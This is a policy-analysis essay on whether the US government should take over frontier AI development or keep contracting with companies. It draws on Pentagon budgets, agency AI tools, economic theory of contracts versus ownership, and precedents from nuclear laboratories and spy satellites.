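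Aschenbrenner worried about a much more powerful company, whose chief executive would command superintelligence and might be able to overthrow the government. He compared this to giving Elon Musk the final say over nuclear weapons. A contract would be little protection against such a person. He also had little faith in the companies' internal checks, which he said had failed the first time anyone tested them.

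A company could also build a uniquely capable model and decline to supply it, and the Pentagon could not then get an equivalent from another company. In the same online question session where Altman discussed nationalization, someone asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to AGI. "No," answered Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships. "We control which models we deploy."

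Even then, the government would have options short of taking over the company. Congress could require the developer to supply the model or hand over a copy of its weights. Aschenbrenner answers that there might be no time for ordinary regulation. He imagined officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they learned that China had stolen the weights. This is a good argument for deciding in advance who would make such decisions, but a contract or a law could establish that just as well as a transfer of ownership could.

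### Objections to a single state project

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model for AGI. It was a secret, military-led effort to build one kind of weapon, whereas AGI would be useful across the economy. Chessen and Martell expect the country that applies AI most widely to benefit most, and they prefer the example of Apollo, which was public and civilian-led. They do not oppose a big federal programme. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which they put at $100 billion today.

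Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that AI also differs from nuclear weapons because a powerful model can be released publicly for anyone to use and improve. Aschenbrenner would reply that military technology often becomes civilian later. Boeing built bombers before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and Aschenbrenner expected companies to sell civilian AI once the initial danger had passed. The disagreement is about whether a lead of a few months could decide a war. If it could, secrecy might be worth a delay in civilian use, but otherwise the delay would sacrifice large civilian benefits for little military gain.

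A merger of the leading laboratories would also end the competition between them, so agencies could no longer change suppliers, which Michael says he needs to be able to do. Chessen and Martell want the government to fund several technical approaches, in case China succeeds with one that American companies have neglected. A single project could fund more than one approach, but its managers would have to resist putting all its resources into the one they favoured. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for government ownership as part of a long history of demands for political control over new technologies.

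Aschenbrenner sees competition as part of the danger because it gives each company a reason to neglect safety to avoid falling behind. A merged project could use some of its lead over China to slow down and fix problems. This would work only if the project had a lead and its leaders were willing to give some of it up.

The objection that government ownership would concentrate power is harder to answer. Chessen and Martell think that secret, centralised development would put power in the hands of a few and make the public more suspicious of AI. Aschenbrenner replies that power over superintelligence will be concentrated anyway, and that courts, elections and the military's own norms have restrained governments for centuries. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. The Harrises want safeguards to prevent any one person or small group from using the technology unchecked.

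Nuclear weapons are a weak example of those safeguards, however. Gibbons points out that the president alone can order a nuclear launch and that members of Congress have proposed laws to limit this power. She is equally worried about single executives deciding when to release powerful models. A state takeover could give one president the authority that a few executives now hold, unless Congress also divided it.

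A state project might also provoke China. Chessen and Martell fear a militarised race that the United States might lose, since China is very good at building power stations and other large infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed. The Obsolete Newsletter criticises the Commission for calling for a race on "threadbare evidence".

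The Harrises accept that their plan risks escalation, but think that a private company approaching superintelligence would provoke China too. This is reasonable, because a foreign government would care more about what the model could do than about who owned it. But the Harrises also want American agencies to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the beginning, which would give China a much clearer reason to retaliate. Aschenbrenner would try to reduce the danger by offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on their own projects.

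### Whether any of the proponents speaks for an agency

None of the main proponents speaks for an agency that buys AI. The Commission advises Congress, Altman and Karp sell to the agencies, and the others work outside government. Ackerman wants the government to take over the companies partly because they are embedding themselves in what he calls the "Security State", so he is not describing what its agencies want.

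The energy secretary, Chris Wright, comes closest to this view. Gibbons reports that Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Harrises would choose it to oversee a national project. But Wright was describing a race already under way among private companies, and the phrase does not show that he wanted the government to own their models.

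The Harrises' interviews are more informative because they included serving officials. But their question about which part of the government should own a superintelligence project presupposed that one existed, so the answers cannot show how many officials wanted such a project. The widespread doubt that the government could run one well is evidence against a strong desire for government ownership, although an official could share that doubt and want to fix the problem.

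A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told the Harrises that legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one laboratory might be. The Harrises explain that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of vulnerable companies. He was predicting how Congress would react, and they do not report where he thought the research should go. Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, publicly opposes a secret, centralised project. He too had left government by the time he wrote, so his view is no more official than the executive's.

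Outside advocates can still influence officials by giving them a plan to adopt in a crisis. Aschenbrenner predicts what officials will want once they believe superintelligence is near, so their current satisfaction with contracts does not refute him. A confirmed Chinese theft of a frontier model would be a better test, since he expected such a discovery to help trigger the project. Agencies that wanted only control would probably respond with guards, vetting and stricter contracts. A request to Congress for a government laboratory, or for the power to take over a company, would be much better evidence that they had come to want ownership.

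## Whether the government could build a frontier model itself

No US agency appears able to train a frontier model today. The government could probably do it within a few years if Congress paid for the computers and let the project match AI companies' salaries. Several agencies have built their own AI tools, using models that companies trained. The Pentagon has asked Congress for a great deal of computing equipment, but no agency has published a plan to train a frontier model from scratch.

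### Money for computers

In the Pentagon's published budgets, "AI" often refers to drones. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the department requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, a record according to CDO Magazine (2025). *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes the same sum as money for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The table combines CDO Magazine's figures with those from a senior defence official in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*.

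| Fiscal 2026 request | Amount | Share of $13.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion | 13% |
| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5% |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2% |
| Software that lets these systems operate and work together | $1.2 billion | 9% |
| AI and automation technologies | $200 million | 1% |

Uncrewed vehicles and vessels account for 90 percent of the money, and their software accounts for most of the rest. Only the last line is for AI in general. The government could spend more on AI than that line shows, since the four frontier AI contracts of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of four times that amount, and the intelligence agencies' detailed budgets are secret.

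Even so, the Pentagon's $200 million was less than one average day of capital spending at Alphabet, which owns Google. Alphabet reported about $91 billion of such spending in 2025, or about $250 million a day, mostly on servers and data centres. Only part of that went on training models, because the total also covers equipment for its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers.

The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. The Pentagon asked for $1,450 billion in all. According to the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2026), $350 billion of that is "mandatory" money, which would come from a separate reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority.

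Drones again receive the most attention, but very little of the money requested for them would help anyone build a language model. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Only $1 billion of the new money is in the ordinary budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a total of $75 billion, including defences against drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would go to "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance.

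The money for AI computing is in other parts of the request. Under an initiative called AI Arsenal, the Pentagon would build hardened data centres at several sites, approve them for highly classified intelligence, and fill them with AI chips and supercomputers. In budget documents quoted by Vincent, officials say they want to stop "funding scattered clusters" of chips. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, puts the cost at $29.5 billion.

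Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a second item, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", and takes "sovereign" to mean computers that the government owns and controls outright. The two items total $33.7 billion. VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*, which relies on the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, puts the total at $46 billion. The source of the extra $12.3 billion is unclear. fedfm's unofficial analysis, *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, estimates that 79 percent of the 2027 AI request is for government computing and 21 percent is for applications, integration and research.

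AI Arsenal alone would cost about a third of what Alphabet spent on capital investment in 2025. The Pentagon could equip a frontier laboratory from this request if the equipment cost less than $29.5 billion. But the laboratory would have to share the computers with the department's other AI users, and it would need more money in later years to keep up with companies that buy new chips every year.

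Congress may also refuse the money. Defence Blog reports that the whole $4.2 billion item depends on the reconciliation bill. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* lists AI investments among what the bill would fund. It also quotes Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, as preferring ordinary appropriations. A department that wanted the computers badly might have put them in its base budget, although the White House may have decided to leave them out.

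The design of AI Arsenal suggests that the Pentagon mainly wants to run models rather than train them. Training a frontier model usually requires a very large number of chips with fast connections between them, so developers tend to put the chips in one place. Several sites, all cleared for secret intelligence, would suit a department that wants to use purchased models without depending on a company's cloud. The evidence is weak, because one of the sites could be big enough for training.

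### Researchers and their pay

Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and AI companies have offered leading researchers many times that. In June 2026 the White House told agencies to recruit technical AI staff using their special hiring and pay powers, which can raise some salaries above that limit. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) predicts that competition from private-sector pay, slow security clearances and conflicts over intellectual property will hamper the administration's planned reserve of outside experts.

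The government could easily afford high salaries for AI researchers if the law allowed them. Aschenbrenner imagined a government project with a few hundred researchers. Paying 300 of them $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, or about 1 percent of the AI Arsenal request. Paying them $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion, or about 5 percent. Ordinary federal salaries for 300 researchers would total less than $60 million, but it might be impossible to recruit them at that pay.

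If civil-service pay is too low to attract AI researchers, a contractor could hire them instead, since the companies that run the nuclear weapons laboratories already employ scientists outside civil-service rules. Pay limits therefore better explain why the government has no frontier AI laboratory staffed by civil servants than why it has no frontier AI laboratory at all.

For now, agencies borrow much of the expertise they need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to adapt its Mythos model and support its use. The NSA may lack people with those skills, or it may have plenty of good engineers who don't know Mythos as well as its makers do. In the second case, the placements would be weak evidence about whether the NSA could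 train its own model.

### What the agencies have built

The best-known government systems are chat tools. An agency writes the software that staff use, connects it to internal documents, and runs it on a model that somebody else built.

| System | Models | Users | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT, Air Force | Open-weight models at first; later "a set of commercial tools" | More than 700,000 | Closed in December 2025, when GenAI.mil replaced it |
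| CamoGPT, Army | Open-weight models from Meta, Google and Mistral | 75,000 in August 2025 | Returned to research use when the Army got a commercial workspace |
| Osiris, CIA | Several commercial models, which the CIA would not name | Thousands of analysts in May 2024 | The CIA planned in 2026 to use several suppliers |

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT in June 2024 to let staff try generative AI on the military's unclassified network. It ran open-weight models on its own servers and did not train them, according to an article on Nordot. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) says that a Pentagon "red team", which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested the models, but it does not say which models they were. NIPRGPT had 80,000 users within three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official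 AI Tool Set*.

The Army started developing CamoGPT in the autumn of 2023 and released it the following spring. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, describes a team of three soldiers and five contractors. "Our team does not train LLMs [large language models]," said Aidan Doyle, one of its data engineers. The team kept the system running for 75,000 people, and could not have done so if it had also had to create the models.

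Doyle's team hoped to make CamoGPT a programme of record, which would give it a regular place in the budget, and to develop an Army-specific model that could interpret the service's acronyms and doctrine. This is a rare published example of government staff wanting a model of their own. But the team could have made one by retraining an open-weight model, so the example does not show that they wanted to build one from scratch.

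The intelligence agencies have taken a similar approach. Defense One (2024) recalls a 2023 report that the CIA was building its own large language model. Osiris, the tool the CIA later described publicly, combined models from various companies. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies used Osiris to summarise unclassified material and ask follow-up questions. The CIA's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, said the agency was trying all the major models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking one another. He would not discuss major uses on classified networks, so the CIA may have had other systems.

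In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described a later version of this policy. He said the agency would put AI assistants inside its own analysis platforms and use several suppliers, because it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its work (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The CIA would own the platforms and could replace the models in them.

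In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, asked outside suppliers to propose a completely new type of model that could extract intelligence from images in response to spoken or written requests. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, complained to Bajak that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography". So an agency can be unhappy with commercial models without wanting to train one itself.

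### Why commercial products replaced government tools

The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. A staff memo quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* linked the date to the end of a contract and acknowledged that GenAI.mil might not meet every need. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink gave a broader reason in a post reproduced by Executive Gov, saying the service was "phasing out legacy AI systems, simplifying our capabilities".

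Neither the memo nor Meink's post says that NIPRGPT gave worse answers than Gemini, the model on GenAI.mil at the time. Quality may still have mattered, because Google spends far more on its models than the laboratory could spend on a chat tool, and officials might not bother to say in public that their own product was inferior. If they chose the better product, their choice is very little evidence of whether they would want a government model of equal quality.

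The Air Force had always meant NIPRGPT to be temporary. Officials called it an "experimental bridge" when they launched it and had planned to close it in 2026 anyway. They apparently expected to replace it, and did not try to develop it into a permanent rival to commercial systems. That is stronger evidence of a preference for buying than its closure, which happened because the Pentagon's leaders had built one portal for everyone.

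The Army had blocked NIPRGPT on its networks earlier, on 17 April 2025. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that soldiers were using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. He also wanted clear rules on keeping records. Apart from security, his main concern was cost. NIPRGPT was free to its users, and he feared that the Air Force would eventually stop paying for it and Army users would lose access.

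Chiulli was objecting to another service's system, and an Army-built tool could have met most of his objections. But a few weeks later, the Army launched a workspace from the company Ask Sage, whose software lets staff switch between several companies' models without moving their data. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists a contract ceiling of $49 million and a five-year ordering period. The Army paid for this commercial interface even though it already had its own tool, CamoGPT, which suggests it did not want to expand CamoGPT into a service-wide product.

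The Army kept CamoGPT anyway. An Army spokesperson says in DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) that the tool became popular "in the absence of an enterprise AI platform" and returned to research once the Army had the commercial workspace, which offered more than 23 models. Army engineers now use CamoGPT to test AI agents and other new techniques. Even if the Army intends to buy most of its AI, it has a reason to keep a small in-house team that can judge what companies are selling.

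The decisions on NIPRGPT and CamoGPT were about who should write and host the software around a model. Neither service had trained the models it used, so neither gave up a government model for a commercial one.

### The Energy Department's laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's national laboratories are the most plausible place for the government to build a frontier model. They have decades of experience with some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Contractors run most of the laboratories.

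However, the government can run a company's model on its own computers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI still owns the model. For some newer AI supercomputers, the department has chosen partnerships in which companies supply equipment and share the computing time, so even the hardware will not always be wholly public.

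President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to link its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and use it to train "scientific foundation models". These are large models that learn from scientific data and help researchers in fields such as materials science or biology. The department would therefore train some models itself, but the order does not call for a general-purpose model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

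Trump devoted one sentence of his June 2026 memorandum to the Genesis Mission, directing the energy secretary to work through it with other agencies to develop ways of applying AI to national security, "including through partnerships with the private sector". He set no deadline and did not mention training a frontier model. The laboratories could use Genesis to gain experience that would help them train one later, especially in running large clusters of chips. They would still need a decision from the president, several years of money from Congress, and many more people who had worked on frontier models.

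### What the June memorandum allows agencies to build

Trump's memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally, or use technology customised by a company or their own staff, when a commercial product is "not appropriate due to security or mission limitations". They must share the result with other national security agencies where possible, which could make an expensive system easier to justify.

The exception is fairly broad, because the memorandum does not define "mission limitations" or require White House approval before an agency builds something. An agency could argue that a supplier's refusal to allow a lawful operation was such a limitation. It would have more trouble justifying a build simply because it wanted to own the model, since the general policy is to adapt commercial or open-source technology.

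Security used to be a stronger reason to build. In 2023 an agency could not easily use the best commercial models on its most secret networks. Defense One reports that by May 2024 Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud with no connection to the internet. Several companies now supply models for classified networks. As suppliers meet more of the security requirements, agencies will need an internal model in fewer cases.

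Trump gave much more practical help to agencies that buy models than to those that build them. He set a deadline for speeding up purchases, but for internal development he set no deadline, provided no money and named no office to lead the work. An agency that already wanted its own model could cite the memorandum in a budget request, but it gives other agencies no reason to start building one.

The memorandum's computing plans would help agencies whether they buy AI models or build them. White House and defence officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to write a roadmap for giving all the national security agencies enough computing power. It should cover the high-security computing centres and a test range where agencies can try AI for national security uses. Congress would have to pay for both. Officials also had 120 days to start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models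 across separate networks. An agency that adapted a model to translate intercepted messages, for example, could then pass it to others.

### Open-weight models as a middle course

An open-weight model lets an agency hold and adapt its own copy without training one from scratch. The Air Force and the Army already held such copies for NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with Nvidia and Reflection could bring this approach to classified networks. If Reflection stopped supplying the department after a dispute, commanders could keep using the version they had and have another contractor retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The Pentagon would get much of the control it sought from Anthropic without having to prevail in a dispute over the company's usage policy.

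In *A retired general's warning* (2026), Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, argues that renting closed models gives a few companies a veto over how the country uses AI. He wants the government to rely much more on open models, and to invest in ones that the United States and its closest allies can inspect, control and run without outside limits. The government could lead the development, work with research institutions, or commission open-weight models for defence.

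Dees supports his case by saying that the country builds its own ships and designs its own weapons. But private companies build most of them, under contracts that let the government set the requirements. His comparison therefore supports stronger rights over AI better than it supports a government laboratory. Dees is a former officer writing a commentary, so he does not speak for the Army.

The main drawback of open-weight models is that the best of them have been less capable than the best closed ones. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos. An agency limited to open-weight models could not have used it, and would have had to wait until an open developer matched Mythos's ability to find security flaws. The gap might not matter for summarising documents, but even a short delay could matter in a contest between hackers.

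An American agency also has fewer open-weight models to choose from than a private user does. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release many of the strongest ones, and the Air Force says it never loaded models from "nation state" actors into NIPRGPT. The Pentagon would therefore depend on a smaller group of American and allied developers, any of which could stop publishing its weights.

Testing is another difficulty. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The Executive Gov article *Tim Kosiba* reports that in August the White House told developers it would leave open-weight models out of the programme. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants access to "all the models", but the agency may be unable to test open-weight models before their release.

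The Pentagon is considering another way to get specialised models without training one from scratch. In March 2026 a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the department was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a company would train a copy of its model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff could see it only in rare cases and with security clearances. Officials first want to test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

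It is unclear who would own the retrained model. The company would presumably claim the original weights and the methods behind them, but the new version would contain secrets that the company could not lawfully take away. The Pentagon might end up with the only usable copy of a model it did not own.

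## What economic theory and earlier technologies say about buying and owning

Anyone who thinks the agencies care only about control must believe that a contract can give them nearly everything ownership would, while those who expect the government to take over AI development must believe that contracts will at some point not be enough. Since the 1930s, economists have studied when a contract can substitute for ownership, mostly by asking why companies make some things themselves and buy others. Their theories predict which arrangement will serve a buyer better. Officials may still want the worse one, but the theories help in judging whether officials' reasons for buying are good.

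### How a buyer comes to depend on a seller

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why a firm makes some things itself and buys others. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains the choice by transaction costs, the costs of dealing with another party, from negotiating a contract to revising it when circumstances change.

He starts from two assumptions about people. The first is that nobody can foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. The second is that some people will exploit a gap when enough is at stake, although most do what they say most of the time. Neither matters much when the buyer can switch suppliers, as an agency buying office chairs can.

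The difficulty comes with specialised assets, which lose value if they are put to another use or serve another customer. They can be machines, sites or the knowledge that employees gain by working with one customer. Many companies may bid for a contract at the start, but once the winner and the buyer have invested in specialised assets, each has few good alternatives to the other, and may still have few when the contract comes up for renewal. If something unexpected happens, either side can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, which economists call hold-up.

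The Pentagon and Anthropic had come to depend on each other in this way. Military staff had built Claude into classified systems, and in October 2026 Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. Anthropic had invested in a security clearance and in Claude Gov, which few other customers could use. When they fell out over two restrictions, neither could easily leave. The department would have been in much the same position if Anthropic had instead tried to double its price.

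Williamson expects buyers to seek more protection as the assets involved become more specialised. An ordinary purchase is enough for generic goods, but more specialised assets require longer contracts with safeguards. Owning the supplier becomes worthwhile when assets are highly specialised and a breakdown would be costly. According to Williamson, researchers had tested such predictions more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly favourable results. He also called the theory under-used in public policy, so its success with companies may not carry over to the Pentagon.

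A buyer can also make itself less dependent on a supplier. Williamson treats specialisation as partly a design choice, because a more standard product may work slightly less well but be easier to replace. Hegseth's rule that AI systems must be modular makes the same trade-off. The military gives up any performance it would gain by building a system tightly around one model, but can replace the model more easily.

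Ownership has drawbacks too, or every organisation would buy all its suppliers. If the government bought an AI company and intervened only when that would clearly help, the company should do at least as well as before, but Williamson explains why nobody could rely on a promise to do this. The government would control the accounts and could shift profits to itself. It could also claim that an intervention was necessary when the intervention was merely convenient. The managers, who no longer owned the assets, might look after them less carefully, and the government would find this hard to prove. Researchers who had expected a share of the profits would foresee some of these problems and might leave.

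Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, applied transaction cost theory to government departments and concluded that they suit some transactions but not others. He concentrated on "sovereign" transactions, of which foreign policy is the standard example. Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object to his treating public provision as a last resort. They also consider his framework underdeveloped and too focused on sovereign administration to suit services such as water and sanitation. Their objection to its scope matters less for military AI, which is much closer to foreign policy than water supply is. But treating public provision as a last resort puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a government laboratory.

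Williamson also presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative whose benefits would exceed the cost of switching. By this standard, today's AI contracts could be efficient even if the government would have done better with its own laboratory from the start.

### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a company. They argue that the choice would not matter if a contract could specify everything, because the government could get the same result from employees or from a contractor. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power they call "residual control rights".

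These rights can be separate from legal title. A company that runs a government-owned prison for a fixed number of years holds them for that period, because it decides how to use the building. In their theory, an agency with a copy of a model's weights and a licence to alter the model freely would also count as the owner, even if the developer kept the title. Their argument for public ownership is therefore largely an argument for government control rather than legal title.

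In their model, a manager runs a facility and can spend effort on two kinds of change that the contract does not cover. One improves quality, and the other cuts costs but harms quality. A private owner can cut costs without the government's permission. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and still keep part of the benefit of the manager's ideas, which weakens the manager's bargaining position.

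Let *i* be the effort spent on improving quality and *e* the effort spent on cutting costs. The improvement is worth β(*i*), and the cost cut saves *c*(*e*) but causes harm of *b*(*e*).

- Society as a whole gains β(*i*) + *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) − *i* − *e*.
- A private owner's choices maximise ½β(*i*) + *c*(*e*) − *i* − *e*.
- A public manager's choices maximise (λ/2)[β(*i*) + *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*)] − *i* − *e*.

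A private owner does not count the harm from cutting costs, so it cuts them too far. λ is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the public manager. It ranges from 0 for an easily replaced manager to 1 for an irreplaceable one. Even an irreplaceable manager gets only half the benefit of an improvement and so puts in too little effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that an improvement takes effort worth 10 and produces a benefit of 30. A private owner gets half the benefit, 15, and so makes the improvement. If λ is one half, a public manager bargains over only half the benefit and gets half of that, 7.5. This is less than the effort, so the manager does not make the improvement.

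Now suppose a cost cut saves 8, takes effort worth 2 and causes 12 in harm that the contract does not cover. The private owner gains 6 and makes the cut. A public manager would need the government's approval, and the government would refuse because the harm is greater than the saving.

| Who runs the facility | Net value of the improvement | Net value of the cost cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner, harm of 12 | 20 | −6 | 14 |
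| Private owner, harm of 40 | 20 | −34 | −14 |
| Public manager, λ = ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreplaceable public manager, λ = 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The private owner does better than the public manager in the third row as long as the harm is below 26. The example departs from the published model, which rules out harm greater than the saving and lets the two sides renegotiate. A government that knew about the cut in advance could pay the company not to make it, but the example assumes that the government finds out too late.

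The last row shows that the choice between public and private supply depends heavily on the government's own staff. An irreplaceable public manager gets 15 for the improvement and therefore makes it. Public ownership then beats private supply unless the harm is below 6. Leading AI researchers are very hard to replace, so a government laboratory might do well if it were free of ordinary federal pay limits.

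The developer of a frontier model could save money in several ways that cause harm the contract doesn't cover. It could spend less time looking for hidden flaws before delivering a new version, or screen its training data less carefully for material planted by an adversary. It could supply a smaller, cheaper model that does as well on the agreed tests but makes more mistakes in a rare dialect. It could also spend less on guarding the weights. The agency itself might not have asked for enough protection, because most of the harm from a foreign state stealing the weights would fall on the country as a whole.

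An agency can cover some of this by contract, by requiring a minimum score on its own secret tests, advance notice of changes, and inspections of the developer's security. But if engineers missed a flaw, the agency would struggle to prove that they had not looked hard enough. Nobody has reliably estimated the size of such harms, so the economic model does not show whether the government should own frontier AI.

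The theory has mainly been applied to prisons, where even a careful contract can leave gaps. A 1990 contract for a privately run prison in Tennessee relied heavily on the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons, but the rules on the use of force were vague and few rules covered the quality of guards. A state review later compared another private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public prisons reported 21 and 51. However, the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and the reviewers rated all three highly.

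In defence, Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and companies have strong reasons to innovate. They favour public ownership of nuclear weapons and the armed forces, because a private owner could refuse to act in an emergency until the government paid a huge sum. A government can dismiss a general on suspicion, but it might have to wait for a company to clearly break its contract before acting against it. They would also keep foreign policy in public hands, because the government changes its mind too often to renegotiate a contract each time.

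A frontier model has something in common with each of these. An agency can test it on known tasks, as it would test a weapon, but may want it to do things next month that the contract didn't mention. Keeping a copy on the agency's own servers would reduce the risk that the supplier withholds the model in an emergency, but not the risk that it withholds the next model.

The basic model also leaves out competition. It assumes one supplier and one customer who can deal only with each other, whereas AI companies compete and have many customers. Competition usually strengthens the case for private supply if buyers can judge quality. But Hart and colleagues point out that public bodies can compete too. The government opened its Livermore laboratory in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos in designing nuclear weapons. It could also set up two rival AI laboratories, though it would have to pay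 for both.

The basic model assumes that officials want what is best for society. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, they find that corrupt politicians sell off too much, because a future owner can afford a larger bribe than a future employee. Politicians who use public jobs to reward supporters keep too much in government hands. In either case, the choice to buy or own would be poor evidence of which works better.

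### Nuclear weapons plants and laboratories

People usually cite the Manhattan Project as the precedent for government ownership of AI, but companies and universities did much of the work. Poneman explains in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that President Roosevelt knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to succeed alone. He enlisted companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to work under federal supervision. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The government still owned the plants and the bombs, despite its shortage of expertise.

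Congress confirmed public ownership in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a new civilian commission the owner of the plants and material for making bombs. Nobody outside the government could lawfully buy a bomb, and the act also barred companies from owning reactors that might have served civilian customers.

The government has kept the weapons sites ever since, but has changed the contractors that run them. Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, recounts that President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to manage the Sandia laboratory in 1949, and that AT&T did so without profit or fee. AT&T left in 1993, and other companies have run Sandia since. At Los Alamos, a consortium replaced the University of California as sole operator in 2006, after a series of security and management failures. Public ownership made such changes easier, because the government could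 hire a new operator and keep the buildings, equipment and most of the staff.

GAO counted eight government-owned, contractor-operated weapons laboratories and plants in 2025. The Navy's reactor programme used a similar arrangement. According to the National Academies, Captain Hyman Rickover moved most of the early work on submarine reactors from a general-purpose laboratory to two others, which General Electric and Westinghouse managed. Both became "captive" laboratories that served his programme alone. Williamson would expect ownership for work this specialised.

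Government ownership has not made construction cheap or quick. *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports GAO's finding that cost overruns on major projects at the nuclear weapons agency rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025. Delays, apparently totaled across all the projects, grew from 9 years to 30. The construction magazine ENR reports that GAO blamed weak early cost estimates, weak project management, and problems overseeing contractors that came from relying on them to run the sites. The overruns show that a government can own a site and still depend heavily on the company that runs it, though they do not show that private ownership would have been cheaper.

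The government did privatise one part of the system, uranium enrichment. From the 1950s Congress let companies own nuclear power stations, which needed enriched uranium as fuel and so became customers of the government's enrichment business. The government sold that business to investors in 1998. The company stopped enriching uranium at its last large American plant in 2013 and went through bankruptcy the next year. The closure left the United States without a large enrichment plant using American technology. It might need one for military purposes, because agreements with allies generally restrict the military use of their technology. Poneman later ran the company's successor, Centrus, so he has experience of both sides of the arrangement.

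### Reconnaissance satellites and commercial images

Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The CIA and the Air Force ran it together. Lockheed built the spacecraft and Itek designed the cameras, but the US government owned the satellites and the pictures. In 1961 the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to manage such programmes, and kept the office's existence secret until 1992.

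For three decades no company sold images anywhere near as detailed, partly because the government did not allow it. Congress began to change this in 1992 with a law on licensing private imaging satellites, and President Clinton set terms for selling high-resolution images in 1994. Ikonos, a private satellite that reached orbit in 1999, could show objects about a metre across. Map-makers, foreign governments and news organisations could now buy images once available only to spies.

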